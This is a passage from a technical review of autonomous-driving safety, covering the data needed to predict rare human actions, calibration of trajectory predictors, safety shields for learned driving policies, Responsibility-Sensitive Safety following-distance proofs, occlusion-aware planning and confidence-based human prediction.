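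Predicting people's intentions runs into the same difficulty as predicting their paths. In a toy example, Cheng and colleagues generated measurements from two possible intentions and looked for measurements that would identify the intention with at most a 10⁻⁸ chance of error. When the measurements for each intention followed a uniform distribution, no measurement in the range met that standard. If a merging car needs that much certainty that another driver will yield, it may therefore never reach it.

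### How much data a rare action requires

Cheng and colleagues then measured how the smallest accurate threshold, δ, changed as they added data. It fell in inverse proportion to the amount of data, so the data required grows as 1/δ. The fit was very close (r² = 0.995), and the relationship held on different motorways and on artificial data. Extending the line to δ = 10⁻⁸ showed that they would need trillions of kilometres of data. By comparison, all the cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018.

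They support the trend with a result from learning theory. Any method that draws a prediction set is sorting trajectories into "inside" and "outside". To guarantee an error of at most δ, it needs a number of examples that grows at least as fast as

(1/δ) ln(1/δ) + V/δ.

V is the VC dimension, which measures the model's flexibility as the largest number of examples that the available regions can sort in every possible way. If V is 100 and δ is 10⁻⁸, the second term is 10 billion trajectories, ignoring a constant factor. No algorithm can get below the bound without extra assumptions.

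The extrapolation to 10⁻⁸ spans more than three orders of magnitude, because a set of 40,000 trajectories provides little evidence about actions rarer than one in 40,000. The theoretical bound also describes the least favourable pattern of behaviour, and real drivers may be easier to learn. But there is reason to expect the 1/δ trend even without the fitted line, because estimating a frequency requires enough occurrences to count. The exact number of kilometres is much less certain than the trend.

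At 30 metres per second, a 10-second trajectory covers 300 metres. If an action occurs in one of every 100 million such trajectories, seeing it once takes about 30 million kilometres of driving on average. Estimating its frequency to within about 10% takes around 100 occurrences, or 3 billion kilometres. The total reaches trillions of kilometres only if the system needs a separate estimate for each kind of situation, and each kind makes up, say, one in 1,000 stretches of road.

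Fleets can now collect enough data for a rough estimate of how often some very rare events occur overall. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained for the robotaxi company Waymo on 447,000 hours of driving, or about 160 million 10-second periods. If eight other road users were in view throughout, an action with a probability of 10⁻⁸ per person per period would appear about 13 times. That is far too few to show which situations make the action more likely, and a prediction set needs that information to be small in safe situations and large in dangerous ones.

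Collecting rare situations deliberately takes fewer resources than recording everything. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites earlier work in which adding rare scenarios to the training data helped more than adding random ones. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), a Waymo dataset of difficult driving, an automatic search kept 0.1% of the miles, and manual review reduced this to 0.03%. A predictor can learn from such a collection what the first half second of a swerve looks like, but not how often people swerve, because the selection has changed the proportions. Correcting for the selection requires the true rate, which still has to come from a count over all the driving.

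The estimates also assume that drivers elsewhere behave like those in the data. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) notes that a predictor trained on drivers who almost always stop at red lights will predict stopping. *SinD 2.0* (2026), a dataset of intersections filmed by drone in several Chinese cities, reports that 18% of motor vehicles ran the red light at one Chongqing site and 42% of non-motorised road users did so in Tianjin. An automatic procedure labelled these violations, so the exact rates may be inaccurate. Even so, an action rare enough to ignore in one city can be routine in another. Cheng and colleagues excluded this kind of error from their test, so their results are more favourable to the models than real driving would be.

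### The curse of rarity

Even when rare events are in the data, a model may learn little from them. Liu and Feng (2024) call this the curse of rarity in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. Training adjusts a neural network in small steps, estimating the best direction for each step, called the gradient, from a batch of examples. If a dangerous action appears once in a million examples and a batch holds 1,000, 99.9% of batches contain no instance of it.

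Liu and Feng compare the usual gradient estimate with one that uses only the safety-critical examples. If the ordinary examples contribute nothing on average to the gradient, both estimates are correct on average, but the variance of the usual one is at least 1/p times as large, where p is the proportion of examples that are safety-critical. The random error is the square root of the variance, so if one example in a million is safety-critical, the usual estimate's error is at least 1,000 times as large. The proof also assumes that the size of an example's gradient is unrelated to whether the example is safety-critical, which Liu and Feng expect to be roughly true only early in training. The theorem therefore explains why learning starts slowly, but it does not prove that a network can never learn a rare behaviour.

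They also point out that the difficulty grows as the system improves, because a safer car produces fewer of the failures it needs to learn from. Standard remedies for unbalanced data, such as giving rare classes more weight, usually work for ratios below 1,000 to one, but the ratio of ordinary to safety-critical driving events often exceeds a million to one.

Liu and Feng suggest training on more data from rare events, building models that reason better from little experience, and making dangerous situations less frequent. They observe that people learn to drive in under 100 hours, so a learner with enough general knowledge may not need to see every rare event. This is a fair objection to any argument from data alone, but it applies more to knowing how to respond to a swerve than to knowing how often swerves happen. Human drivers also do not know whether swerves happen once in a million periods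 or once in 100 million.

Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) write in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* that systems that try to predict such probabilities tend either to be overly conservative or to overlook dangerous events. The method they propose trains a model in stages and raises the proportion of critical examples at each stage.

### What newer prediction models measure

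Prediction models have improved a great deal since 2021, but the usual accuracy measures show little about how well they predict rare behaviour. The most common, average displacement error, is the mean distance between predicted and true positions. If 999 predictions are off by half a metre and one is off by 20 metres, the average is 0.52 metres. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) warns that such averages may hide rare but large failures, and *Beyond ADE and FDE* (2025) found that leading models performed significantly worse in challenging nuScenes scenes.

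The best evidence on the effect of scale comes from Baniodeh and colleagues, who trained 84 models of up to 118 million parameters and found that accuracy improved predictably with computing power for cars, pedestrians and cyclists. Their models predict each small step of movement from a fixed list of possible steps, so they don't assume a Gaussian distribution. This answers one of Cheng and colleagues' two criticisms. The other, about data, still applies, because the probability a model assigns to a sequence of steps that hardly ever occurs in training depends mostly on how the network happens to generalise.

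The training loss in that study, cross-entropy, is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the movement that actually happened. This loss rewards accurate probabilities, but it weights each action by how often it occurs. If an action has a true probability of one in a million and the model gives it one in 100 million, the average loss rises by less than five millionths, which is too little to notice on a scaling curve. The loss also seemed to be approaching a floor, and Baniodeh and colleagues could not determine whether that floor reflects real randomness in human behaviour or limits of their data and inputs.

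A planner usually works with a sample of the model's predicted futures. The largest sample in the study was 1,024 futures, which has about a 10% chance of including a future with a probability of one in 10,000. The researchers then merged each sample into six representative paths for scoring, and a single unusual path can easily disappear in the merging.

Some recent work does measure harder cases separately. *SAIL* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) grades trajectories by prediction error, collision risk and complexity of movement, because a rare movement may be easy to predict and a common one very dangerous. Its method reduced error on the hardest 1% of cases by up to 28.8% compared with leading alternatives. *LongComp* (Stoler, Francis and Oh, 2025) kept some combinations of circumstances out of the training data. A leading model did 5.0% worse on new combinations of familiar circumstances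 and 14.7% worse in a more open test, and the paper's changes reduced these gaps to 2.8% and 11.5%. These are useful gains, but the hardest 1% is still a million times more common than an event at 10⁻⁸, and a smaller error in metres doesn't establish that the probabilities are right.

In *Mode Collapse Happens*, Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues (2025) studied a question closer to the merging problem. They tested whether AgentFormer, a neural network that predicts five possible futures for the whole scene, correctly predicts which vehicle goes first when two vehicles' paths cross. Only 351 of 16,756 pairs of vehicles in nuScenes (2.1%) met their definition of a safety-critical interaction. In about 70% of the moments they sampled, all five futures had the same vehicle going first, although both orders were still physically possible. The most likely of the five futures had the right order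 74% of the time, compared with 81% for a simple rule that every vehicle keeps its speed and direction.

In 2 of the 41 test pairs, none of the five predicted futures had the right order, even just before it became inevitable. This is more serious than leaving out an order that is possible but very unlikely, which may do no harm. The sample is small and AgentFormer is not among the largest current models, so the result is more a warning about how to test models than a measure of how good they are now.

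The most direct check is to count how often people stay inside the predicted regions. Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, did this for pedestrians, using training and test data from the same places. For Social-LSTM, a well-known neural predictor, regions that should have held 99% of true positions held about 89% on average, so people left them roughly 11 times as often as the expected 1%. Training the same network to match its stated confidence levels raised the figure to about 94%, but people still left the regions about six times as often as expected.

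Better calibration could make a large practical difference. When the researchers placed a simulated robot among recorded pedestrians, retraining another predictor in the same way cut the robot's collision rate from 29% to 15% in the most crowded scene, but made collisions more frequent in some others.

The remaining failures are mostly the kind Cheng and colleagues would expect. Most of *MoCAR*'s (2026) errors occur when the model predicts the most natural continuation of the road but the driver makes a later or less common manoeuvre. *UniMotion* (2026) has difficulty with sudden turns, and *SHARP* (2026) attributes its failures largely to movements that nobody could anticipate at the time of prediction. None of these studies tests whether predicted probabilities remain accurate below one in 1,000, so they neither confirm nor refute the claim about 10⁻⁸.

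### Why a second predictor does not help

Engineers usually reach very low failure rates by combining less reliable parts that fail independently. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) gives an example with two sensing systems, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar (laser scanning). If each fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail together about once in 100 million hours.

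Cheng and colleagues explain why this does not work for predicting people. Fog may blind a camera and leave the radar working, but two predictors that watch the same driver receive the same information about what the driver will do. If the driver swerves without warning, both miss it. Suppose each predictor misses one action in 10,000. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same action one time in 100 million. But if 1% of each predictor's misses come from drivers who gave no warning, both will miss at least one action in a million, 100 times as many.

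Extra sensors can help a car notice a swerve once it has begun and react better, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about what will happen in the next few seconds.

### When a violation becomes a collision

A driver can leave the prediction set without hitting anything. The driver may have moved away from the car or into empty road, and either vehicle may still brake. Suppose violations happen once in 1,000 periods, one violation in 1,000 brings the two vehicles into conflict, and one conflict in 100 ends in a collision. The collision rate is then 10⁻⁸ per period, even though δ is 0.001. Cheng and colleagues compare the δ of a prediction set with a human figure from road-safety data, so they are comparing violations with actual harm. This seriously weakens the claim that prediction sets themselves must reach 10⁻⁸.

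However, the other two factors are hard to establish, and the planner affects them. A car that treats everything outside the prediction set as free space may drive along the set's edge, which makes a conflict more likely when somebody crosses that edge. The most surprising movements also tend to be abrupt, so they leave the least time to brake. A designer who wants a guarantee must also prove limits on these factors, which again depend on rare human behaviour.

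How much braking helps depends on where the other vehicle is. If a car reacts to a surprise after half a second and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, two seconds after the surprise it is 9 metres behind where it would have been. That is enough to avoid many drivers who cut in ahead. But if a driver alongside crosses a 1.5-metre gap in one second, the car has fallen back only 1 metre when they collide. The two-second window in the motorway experiment is therefore too strict for some conflicts and about right for others.

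Human drivers are evidence that low crash rates don't require accurate probabilities for rare actions. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) models drivers as assuming that others will follow the rules unless there are signs that they won't. An oncoming car could cross the centre line at any moment, but nobody could drive normally while planning for that, so drivers assume the car will stay in its lane and react if it doesn't.

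Cheng and colleagues show that a designer cannot get a guarantee at 10⁻⁸ just by learning a distribution of human movement from recordings, and the objections about braking and near misses do not change that conclusion. Their argument does not rule out a car driving safely among people. They propose combining learned predictions with behavioural contracts, which are explicit rules that other road users must keep, such as not pretending to yield and then speeding up. The designer no longer has to estimate how often drivers break these rules, but the guarantee fails when a driver breaks one.

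## Blocking actions that could end in a collision

A designer who cannot estimate how often people do rare things can still put a shield between the policy and the car's controls. The shield checks each of the car's actions against a stated prediction of what other people might do. The safety argument depends only on the shield and the prediction, so the policy can be a neural network that nobody can analyse.

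### The check before each action

Most shields repeat a cycle like this one, often several times a second:

1. The policy proposes an action, or ranks all the actions open to it.
2. A predictor works out a prediction set for every nearby person and vehicle.
3. The checker works out the space the car would occupy if it took each action and then braked to a stop.
4. The checker removes every action that would put the car inside a prediction set at the same moment.
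5. The car takes the policy's favourite among the remaining actions. If none remain, it carries out a fallback, usually the braking manoeuvre that the checker approved in the previous cycle.

The braking in the third step keeps the method working over time. A car could pass a check that covers only the next half second and still be left with no safe options. If every approved action includes a way to stop afterwards, the car has a fallback whenever the next check fails. A car that starts in a safe position therefore stays safe as long as everybody stays inside their prediction sets.

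When the checker uses a worst-case prediction, it blocks the merging car from accelerating into a 2-metre gap but lets it creep forward as long as there is enough lane left to stop in.

A shield suits a system that is still learning. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles*, points out that a designer who wanted to verify a driving policy in advance would have to determine every traffic situation that could occur, and repeat the work after every update to the policy. A shield only has to check the car's current situation, so the policy can change at any time and explore freely among the actions the shield allows.

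### Two tests of shielded learning

Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, trained policies to turn at a simulated junction without signs, where traffic moved at up to 13.4 metres per second (30 miles per hour). The policy could wait, or set off at one of three accelerations. The shield predicted that each approaching car would hold its speed, and added a margin of 2 metres for detection errors plus an amount that grew with time. The researchers fitted this growing amount to recorded prediction errors, aiming for a margin of six standard deviations. The shield removed any acceleration for which the predicted positions overlapped before the turn was complete, with waiting at the junction as the fallback.

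Training each network took 20,000 simulated trials and caused no collisions. This is a good result for trial and error, but it is statistically compatible with a true collision rate of up to about one in 6,700 trials. The simulated drivers also followed a standard car-following model, so they were easier to predict than real ones.

The drawback was delay. Each trial allowed 20 seconds after the shield first permitted a turn, and some ran out of time. Timeouts became more common as one policy learned to keep further from other cars, and the researchers could adjust this by changing the timeout penalty. The learned policies still did much better than a simple rule that used the same predictions with a wider fixed margin. They tended to wait a little longer in sparse traffic and to take an opening at once in dense traffic.

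Isele and colleagues also derived a limit on how often the shield's predictions could fail. By Chebyshev's inequality, if the errors are symmetric, the chance that a driver ends up more than k standard deviations closer than predicted is at most 1/(2k²). With m drivers nearby, the chance that any of them does so is at most m/(2k²). The inequality doesn't require a Gaussian distribution, so it avoids the errors that Cheng and colleagues found at low thresholds, but the guarantee is weak. At six standard deviations the limit is 1.4% for each driver, and a limit of 10⁻⁸ would need a margin of about 7,000 standard deviations. Isele and colleagues argue that drivers' own efforts to avoid a crash add to the margin. They accept that their guarantee is weaker than others in the field, because it assumes that drivers follow a known distribution and are not adversarial.

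Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, tested a stricter shield that used worst-case predictions. They worked with highD, the German motorway recordings that Cheng and colleagues also used. They removed one vehicle from each roughly 12-second recording, and the policy had to get from that vehicle's first position to its last. It could change lane to the left or right, or stay in its lane. The prediction sets covered every movement allowed by physics and certain traffic rules, such as the ban on reversing on a motorway. The fallback was a cruise control designed to keep a safe distance indefinitely.

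The researchers trained two types of neural network with and without the shield, then tested each policy with and without it. In the table, the first figure is for a simple network and the second for one with a memory of earlier inputs.

| Shield in training | Shield in use | Tests with a collision | Tests that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.8%, 1.3% | 97.1%, 95.0% |
| Yes | Yes | 0%, 0% | 75.4%, 87.5% |
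| No | Yes | 0%, 0% | about 87% for both |
| Yes | No | 27%, 23% | 62% and 25% lower than with no shield at all |

The shield eliminated the collisions that the researchers counted, but it also reduced the share of tests that reached the goal by 8 to 22 percentage points. Policies trained with the shield crashed in about a quarter of tests without it (last row), because they had never experienced a dangerous situation or the penalty for one. The shield therefore has to stay on after training, whenever the car drives.

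In the third row, policies that trained in simulation without a shield and received one afterwards did at least as well as those that had one throughout. Shielded training needed one million steps instead of three million, but the extra checking made it 16 times slower overall. The case for using a shield during training is therefore strongest when a system has to learn in the physical world.

Two features of the experiment make the zeros less impressive. First, the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, so they could not brake for the learning car. Krasowski and colleagues left out collisions that the learning car did not cause, such as being hit from behind. This is fair to the policy, since a real driver might have braked, but it means the zeros do not cover every crash. Second, the traffic was light. The human drivers changed lanes only about once in ten recordings, so most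 tasks could be completed by staying in lane. The shielded policies matched the human drivers' average speed on these roads, but the researchers acknowledge that the policies drive more cautiously than people in dense traffic.

More recent studies also support keeping a shield in use, though some shields still allow crashes. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) reports two collisions in 400 simulated runs with a shield in medium traffic, and suggests tuning how many steps ahead the shield predicts. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) describes a test without a shield, in which ten policies were trained with each of three safety rewards and then moved to a map they had not trained on. Every policy collided there, and the paper concludes that learning alone does not carry safety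 over to new roads.

### The price of assuming the worst

A worst-case prediction can leave a car with almost nothing it may do, and a stopping-distance calculation shows why. A car travelling at speed v needs a distance of

vτ + v²/(2b)

to stop, where τ is the delay before it brakes and b is its deceleration. Take the 13.4 metres per second of the simulated junction, a delay of 0.2 seconds and hard braking at 8 metres per second squared. The car covers 2.7 metres before it starts to brake and 11.2 metres while braking, or about 13.9 metres in all.

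Now suppose people are standing along the pavement, and the prediction allows for any of them stepping into the road 2 metres ahead of the car. The car can stop in time only if 0.2v + v²/16 is at most 2, which limits it to about 4.3 metres per second, or 15 kilometres an hour. At that speed, a 200-metre street would take 47 seconds instead of 15. Faster computers would not help much, because even with no delay the limit would rise only to 5.7 metres per second. If the prediction allows for someone stepping out directly in front of the bumper, the car cannot safely move at all.

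A car driving at 13.4 metres per second will hit a person who steps out 2 metres ahead before its brakes begin to work. Human drivers accept this risk because almost everyone on a pavement stays there.

Adding traffic rules to the safety check can leave a car with no permitted action. In *SanDRA* (2025), a language model proposes driving decisions and a checker tests them against prediction sets. In one example, the checker found a safe action under worst-case predictions of the other vehicles. When the car also had to obey formal versions of the traffic rules, the checker found none, and the car braked to a standstill.

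Krasowski warns that a loose definition of safety can leave a checker able to approve only trivial actions, such as standing still at a city intersection. Roboticists call the general difficulty the freezing robot problem. A car that never moves can have a low collision rate, so *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also reports a "frozen rate", the share of runs in which the car neither crashes nor gets through an intersection within 25 seconds.

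### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, is a set of rules that assumes other people drive within reasonable limits. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They started from the same difficulty with data as Cheng and colleagues, and noted that any change to the software would restart the count of hours driven. They therefore looked for rules whose safety they could prove without estimating how often people behave in particular ways.

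The rules turn five ideas from ordinary driving into mathematics: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. The first leads to a minimum following distance.

Consider a car travelling at speed v behind another travelling at speed u. If the lead car brakes, the following car may take up to ρ seconds to respond. In the worst case it accelerates at a for the whole of that time, covering vρ + ½aρ² and reaching a speed of v + aρ. It then brakes at b and covers a further (v + aρ)²/(2b). The lead car brakes no harder than B, so it travels at least u²/(2B) before it stops. The initial gap must cover the difference:

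d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative.

The formula compares the two cars' positions only once both have stopped. That is enough because the following car is assumed to brake more gently than the lead car. Once the following car is faster, it stays faster, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. If the gap never starts to shrink, it is smallest at the beginning.

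Suppose both cars are moving at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres an hour) and the response time is 0.5 seconds. The accelerations are a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, sample values cited by Hasuo (2022) in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*. The following car travels 7.75 metres before it brakes and 32 metres while braking. The lead car travels about 14.1 metres, so the minimum gap is about 25.7 metres.

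Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then prove that a car following the rule will never hit the one in front. A collision cannot happen while the gap is larger than d, so the gap must shrink to d before any collision. From that moment the rule requires the following car to respond within ρ seconds and brake at b or harder, and the calculation shows that it will stop in time. Once the gap is larger than d again, the car drives normally and the same argument applies. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a version of the proof for movement along the road, built in KeYmaera X, a program for proving theorems about moving systems. Using the program reduces the chance of a mathematical error, but it cannot check whether real drivers brake no harder than B.

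The result depends heavily on such numbers. If the designer lets the following car brake at 7 instead of 4 metres per second squared, the minimum gap falls from 25.7 to about 12 metres, but the car must brake harder. In the lane-change experiment, Krasowski and colleagues used a response time of 0.32 seconds and assumed that both vehicles could brake at up to 11.5 metres per second squared. Their formula gives a safe distance of only 4.8 metres when both cars travel at 15 metres per second. Each distance follows correctly from its assumptions, but 4.8 metres could easily be too short if the following car's tyres are worn or the road is wet.

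### A proof about causing crashes

The proof shows that a car which follows the rules will not cause a crash, provided that its sensors are accurate and other people keep within the assumed limits. The car could still be in a crash that someone else causes, and the only way to rule that out is not to drive. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car surrounded by other vehicles on a motorway, which may be unable to avoid a crash if one of them swerves into it.

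A lead car can also stop faster than its brakes allow, for example by hitting a stationary lorry. If it stops dead, the last term in the formula disappears and the following car needs about 39.8 metres instead of 25.7, so the shorter distance no longer guarantees that it can avoid a crash. A car that had kept the shorter distance and braked at 4 metres per second squared would hit the wreck at about 10.6 metres per second. If it could brake at 8 metres per second squared, it would stop with about 2 metres to spare, and the rule about avoiding crashes would require it to try.

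Pedestrians are the clearest example of how a car can cause harm without being at fault. On some roads, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give cars priority and let them drive as if a person on the pavement will stay there. If somebody steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car "is not responsible". In the stopping-distance example, this assumption allows the car to drive at 13.4 metres per second instead of 4.3. A person who steps out 2 metres ahead will be hit at full speed, which does not contradict the proof because the proof does not cover such cases.

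On a residential street, the rules give pedestrians priority but still limit how far they are assumed to move. With a response time of half a second and an acceleration and braking rate of 2 metres per second squared, a standing person is assumed to need only 50 centimetres to set off and stop again. The car must be able to stay out of a circle of that radius around the person. Most adults waiting to cross would probably notice the car and stop, but a toddler chasing a ball might not, so a driver would most want a larger margin around toddlers.

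The rules can even leave nobody clearly responsible for a crash. Suppose three cars are in one lane, and the first has stopped. The second swerves around it at the last moment, and the third, whose driver couldn't see the stopped car until then, hits it. The third driver kept a proper distance from the second car, and the rules allowed them to assume that the second driver was doing the same with anything ahead. The second driver behaved badly but was not in the crash. The alternative would be to require every driver to leave enough room to stop for a stationary car hidden behind the vehicle in front. At 30 metres per second, with braking at 10 metres per second squared, that takes about 45 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that people commonly drive much closer on motorways.

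### People the car cannot see

Worst-case predictions are hardest to use when something blocks the view, because there is no observed position to start from. If a car whose view of the road is blocked by a building has to allow for a hidden vehicle moving at any speed, it can never pull out, because at some speed the hidden vehicle would always arrive in time to hit it. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety limits the speed that a car has to allow for from hidden road users, with a higher limit where they have priority.

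*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes three collisions between Waymo cars and road users who had been hidden behind other vehicles. In San Francisco, one Waymo collided with a passenger car that had been behind a city bus in October 2023, and another struck a cyclist who had been behind a delivery truck in February 2024. In Phoenix in April 2024, a third collided with a left-turning car that had been hidden by an SUV. The injuries were minor. Nyberg and colleagues observe that these situations were hard for human drivers too, who also failed to avoid some of the collisions.

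The method reduces unnecessary caution by using a record of what the car has seen. Suppose the car sees 30 metres of empty side road before a bus blocks its view. One second later, a hidden vehicle within the speed limit of 15 metres per second can have moved at most 15 metres closer, so the nearest 15 metres must still be empty. Without this record, the car would have to treat the whole stretch as possibly occupied.

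The planner then prepares for two outcomes. In the first, visible road users move as predicted and nobody emerges from the hidden area. In the second, a hidden road user may do anything the rules allow. The car may start to act on the first outcome only if it can still avoid a collision in the second. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a similar idea in *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving*. They calculate where imaginary "phantom vehicles" could go and use the result to set a speed limit that changes as the car approaches a blind spot.

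Both methods have worked in simulation. Nyberg and colleagues' guarantee covers hidden road users who follow the rules, and it assumes that the car detects everything in its line of sight. The guarantee does not cover a cyclist who rides out from behind a truck against a red light.

A hidden vehicle can obey the traffic rules and still end up in a collision with the car. In *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions*, Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri (2026) searched for the most troublesome legal path a hidden vehicle could take, consistent with everything the car had seen so far. They found avoidable collisions in six of eight scenes. In the other two they found no legal path that led to a collision, but the search was finite and could have missed one. Such a search can find weaknesses in a planner, but it cannot prove that none remain.

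### Contracts between road users

Hasuo describes the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety as contracts, under which each road user must keep to certain limits and may assume that everyone else does too. In the example of one car following another, the lead driver must brake no harder than 8 metres per second squared, and the following driver must keep the required distance, respond within half a second and brake at 4 metres per second squared or more. If both drivers comply, they don't crash, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove the same result for a wider set of situations that includes junctions and blocked views. The behavioural contracts that Cheng and colleagues proposed are the same kind of rule.

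A contract also restricts the automated car, which can be a problem in an emergency. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a car taking evasive action must not brake harder than the limit that other drivers rely on. Suppose that limit is 8 metres per second squared, but the car can brake at 11.5. A child steps out 12 metres ahead when the car is travelling at 13.4 metres per second. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car would stop after about 10.5 metres at full braking. If it kept to the limit, it would hit the child at about 5.5 metres per second. Few people would want the car to keep to the contract in that case, at least if the road behind was clear.

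The contracts also have to cover a great many types of situation, each with its own rule and proof. Hasuo accepts that a complete set would take an enormous effort. In the meantime, he suggests using the available rules as a shield around a more complicated controller. When no rule covers a situation, the controller chooses an action as well as it can, but the guarantee does not apply. This is a sensible way to use incomplete rules, but readers could easily take "provably safe" to include situations that no rule covers.

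The engineering organisation IEEE has tried to standardise which assumptions developers must consider. Its standard 2846 (IEEE, 2022) lists the minimum set of assumptions about other road users' "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour that a model of safe driving must take into account in a set of driving scenarios. IEEE published the standard in April 2022 and approved an amendment in 2025. Developers still need numbers for quantities such as the hardest braking to expect, and IEEE (2025) published separate guidance on choosing and validating them.

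A common list of assumptions makes it easier to see which ones a company has made and harder for the company to leave out inconvenient ones, but people may still behave unpredictably. IEEE's working group says the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system and does not cover errors in perception or prediction. A car could therefore use suitable assumptions about pedestrians and still fail to recognise a pedestrian.

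### How much to assume

The following-distance formula gives rough numbers for the choice. In the table, both cars travel at 15 metres per second, and only the hardest braking assumed for the car ahead changes. The last column shows how many 4-metre cars could pass along one lane in an hour if each kept exactly the minimum gap.

| Hardest braking expected (m/s²) | Minimum gap (m) | Cars per hour in one lane |
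|---|---|---|
| 6 | 21.0 | 2,160 |
| 8 | 25.7 | 1,820 |
| 10 | 28.5 | 1,660 |
| Stops dead | 39.8 | 1,230 |

A designer who assumes the lead car will brake at no more than 6 gets the most traffic through, but loses the guarantee whenever a driver brakes at 7. Allowing for a car that stops dead covers every case, but reduces the lane's capacity by about a third compared with assuming 8. Following is one of the easier cases, because the worst thing a lead car can do is stop. A guarantee restricts the car much more when people can move into its path from the side, as the pavement example showed.

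Merging is harder still. At 5 metres per second, the same values of ρ, a, b and B require a gap of about 5.7 metres both in front of the merging car and behind it, so a 4-metre car could enter only a space of at least 15.4 metres. In the dense traffic of the merging example, a car with this shield would wait until somebody made that much room. To let it merge sooner, its designers would have to assume that the driver behind will slow down once it starts to move in, and the guarantee would then fail with any driver who did not.

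Better engineering can make this choice easier. Faster responses shorten the gaps, and remembering what the car has seen reduces the number of places where a hidden vehicle could be. But neither can determine whether people will behave as assumed. How safe an assumption is depends on how often people break it, so rare behaviour must still be estimated, which the proofs were meant to avoid. Some rules are broken often. At the Chongqing intersection in *SinD 2.0*, a shield that assumed drivers would stop at red lights would be wrong many times a day.

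Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the limits, because the limits define what every driver, human or machine, may assume about the others. This would at least make the choice public. A regulator who raised the expected braking rate from 8 to 10 would accept slower traffic to cover more emergency stops. The regulator would still have to decide how much protection to give a person who steps off the pavement without looking.

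## Correcting predictions when people act unexpectedly

A shield's assumptions about people are usually fixed in advance, but a robot can adjust its predictions as it moves. If somebody walks somewhere to which the model had assigned a very low probability, the robot can widen the prediction set around that person and keep further away. Researchers have developed two main ways to do this. One estimates how well a model of human behaviour fits the person nearby, and the other sets safety margins using a record of past prediction errors.

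### The noisy-rational model

Many robots predict people's movements by assuming that they are heading for a goal, more or less efficiently. The noisy-rational model gives each action u that a person could take in position x the probability

P(u | x) = exp(βQ(x, u)) / Σ exp(βQ(x, u′)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions u′. Q is the value of an action to the person, and β sets how strongly people favour the better actions. When β is zero, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1.

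*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses this model for a small drone flying near a person on foot. Q for a step is minus the total distance the person would walk to the goal if they took that step first. Suppose the goal is a door 5 metres straight ahead, and the person can step 1 metre forwards, left, right or back. The whole walk is 5 metres if they step forwards, about 6.1 metres if they step to either side and 7 metres if they step back. With β at 10, the model gives the forward step a probability above 99.99% and a step to the left about one in 59,000. With β at 0.05, each of the four steps has a probability of roughly 25%.

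Fisac and colleagues treat β, usually called the rationality coefficient, as a measure of how well the model fits the person at a given moment. They call it model confidence, because a low value need not mean that the person is irrational. Somebody who walks around a puddle that the robot cannot detect is behaving sensibly, even though the model gives that path a low probability.

### Lowering confidence after a surprise

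The robot keeps a probability, b(β), for each of about ten possible values of β. After every observed step it applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each probability by how likely the step was under that value and then rescaling so that they add up to 1:

new b(β) ∝ P(u | x; β) × old b(β).

In an example with just two possible values of β, 10 and 0.05, the robot initially assigns a 99% probability to 10. The person then steps left. The product for β = 10 is 0.99 × 0.000017, or about 0.000017, and the product for β = 0.05 is 0.01 × 0.25, or 0.0025. After rescaling, the probability that β is 10 falls from 99% to 0.7%.

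The planner rejects any position where the chance of a collision is above 1%. Before the surprise, the chance of the person stepping left was about 0.25%, so the drone could plan to fly through the space on their left. Afterwards, each direction has a probability of about 25%, so the planner avoids them all. Between observations, the drone also shifts a little probability back towards an even spread, so that old evidence gradually counts for less and confidence can recover.

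The correction comes too late for the first surprising step, because the space on the left counted as safe until the person moved into it. This delay matters more at higher speeds. The drone flew at no more than 0.25 metres per second, so it would travel at most 25 centimetres during a wrong prediction that lasted a second. A car at 13.4 metres per second would travel more than 13 metres in that time.

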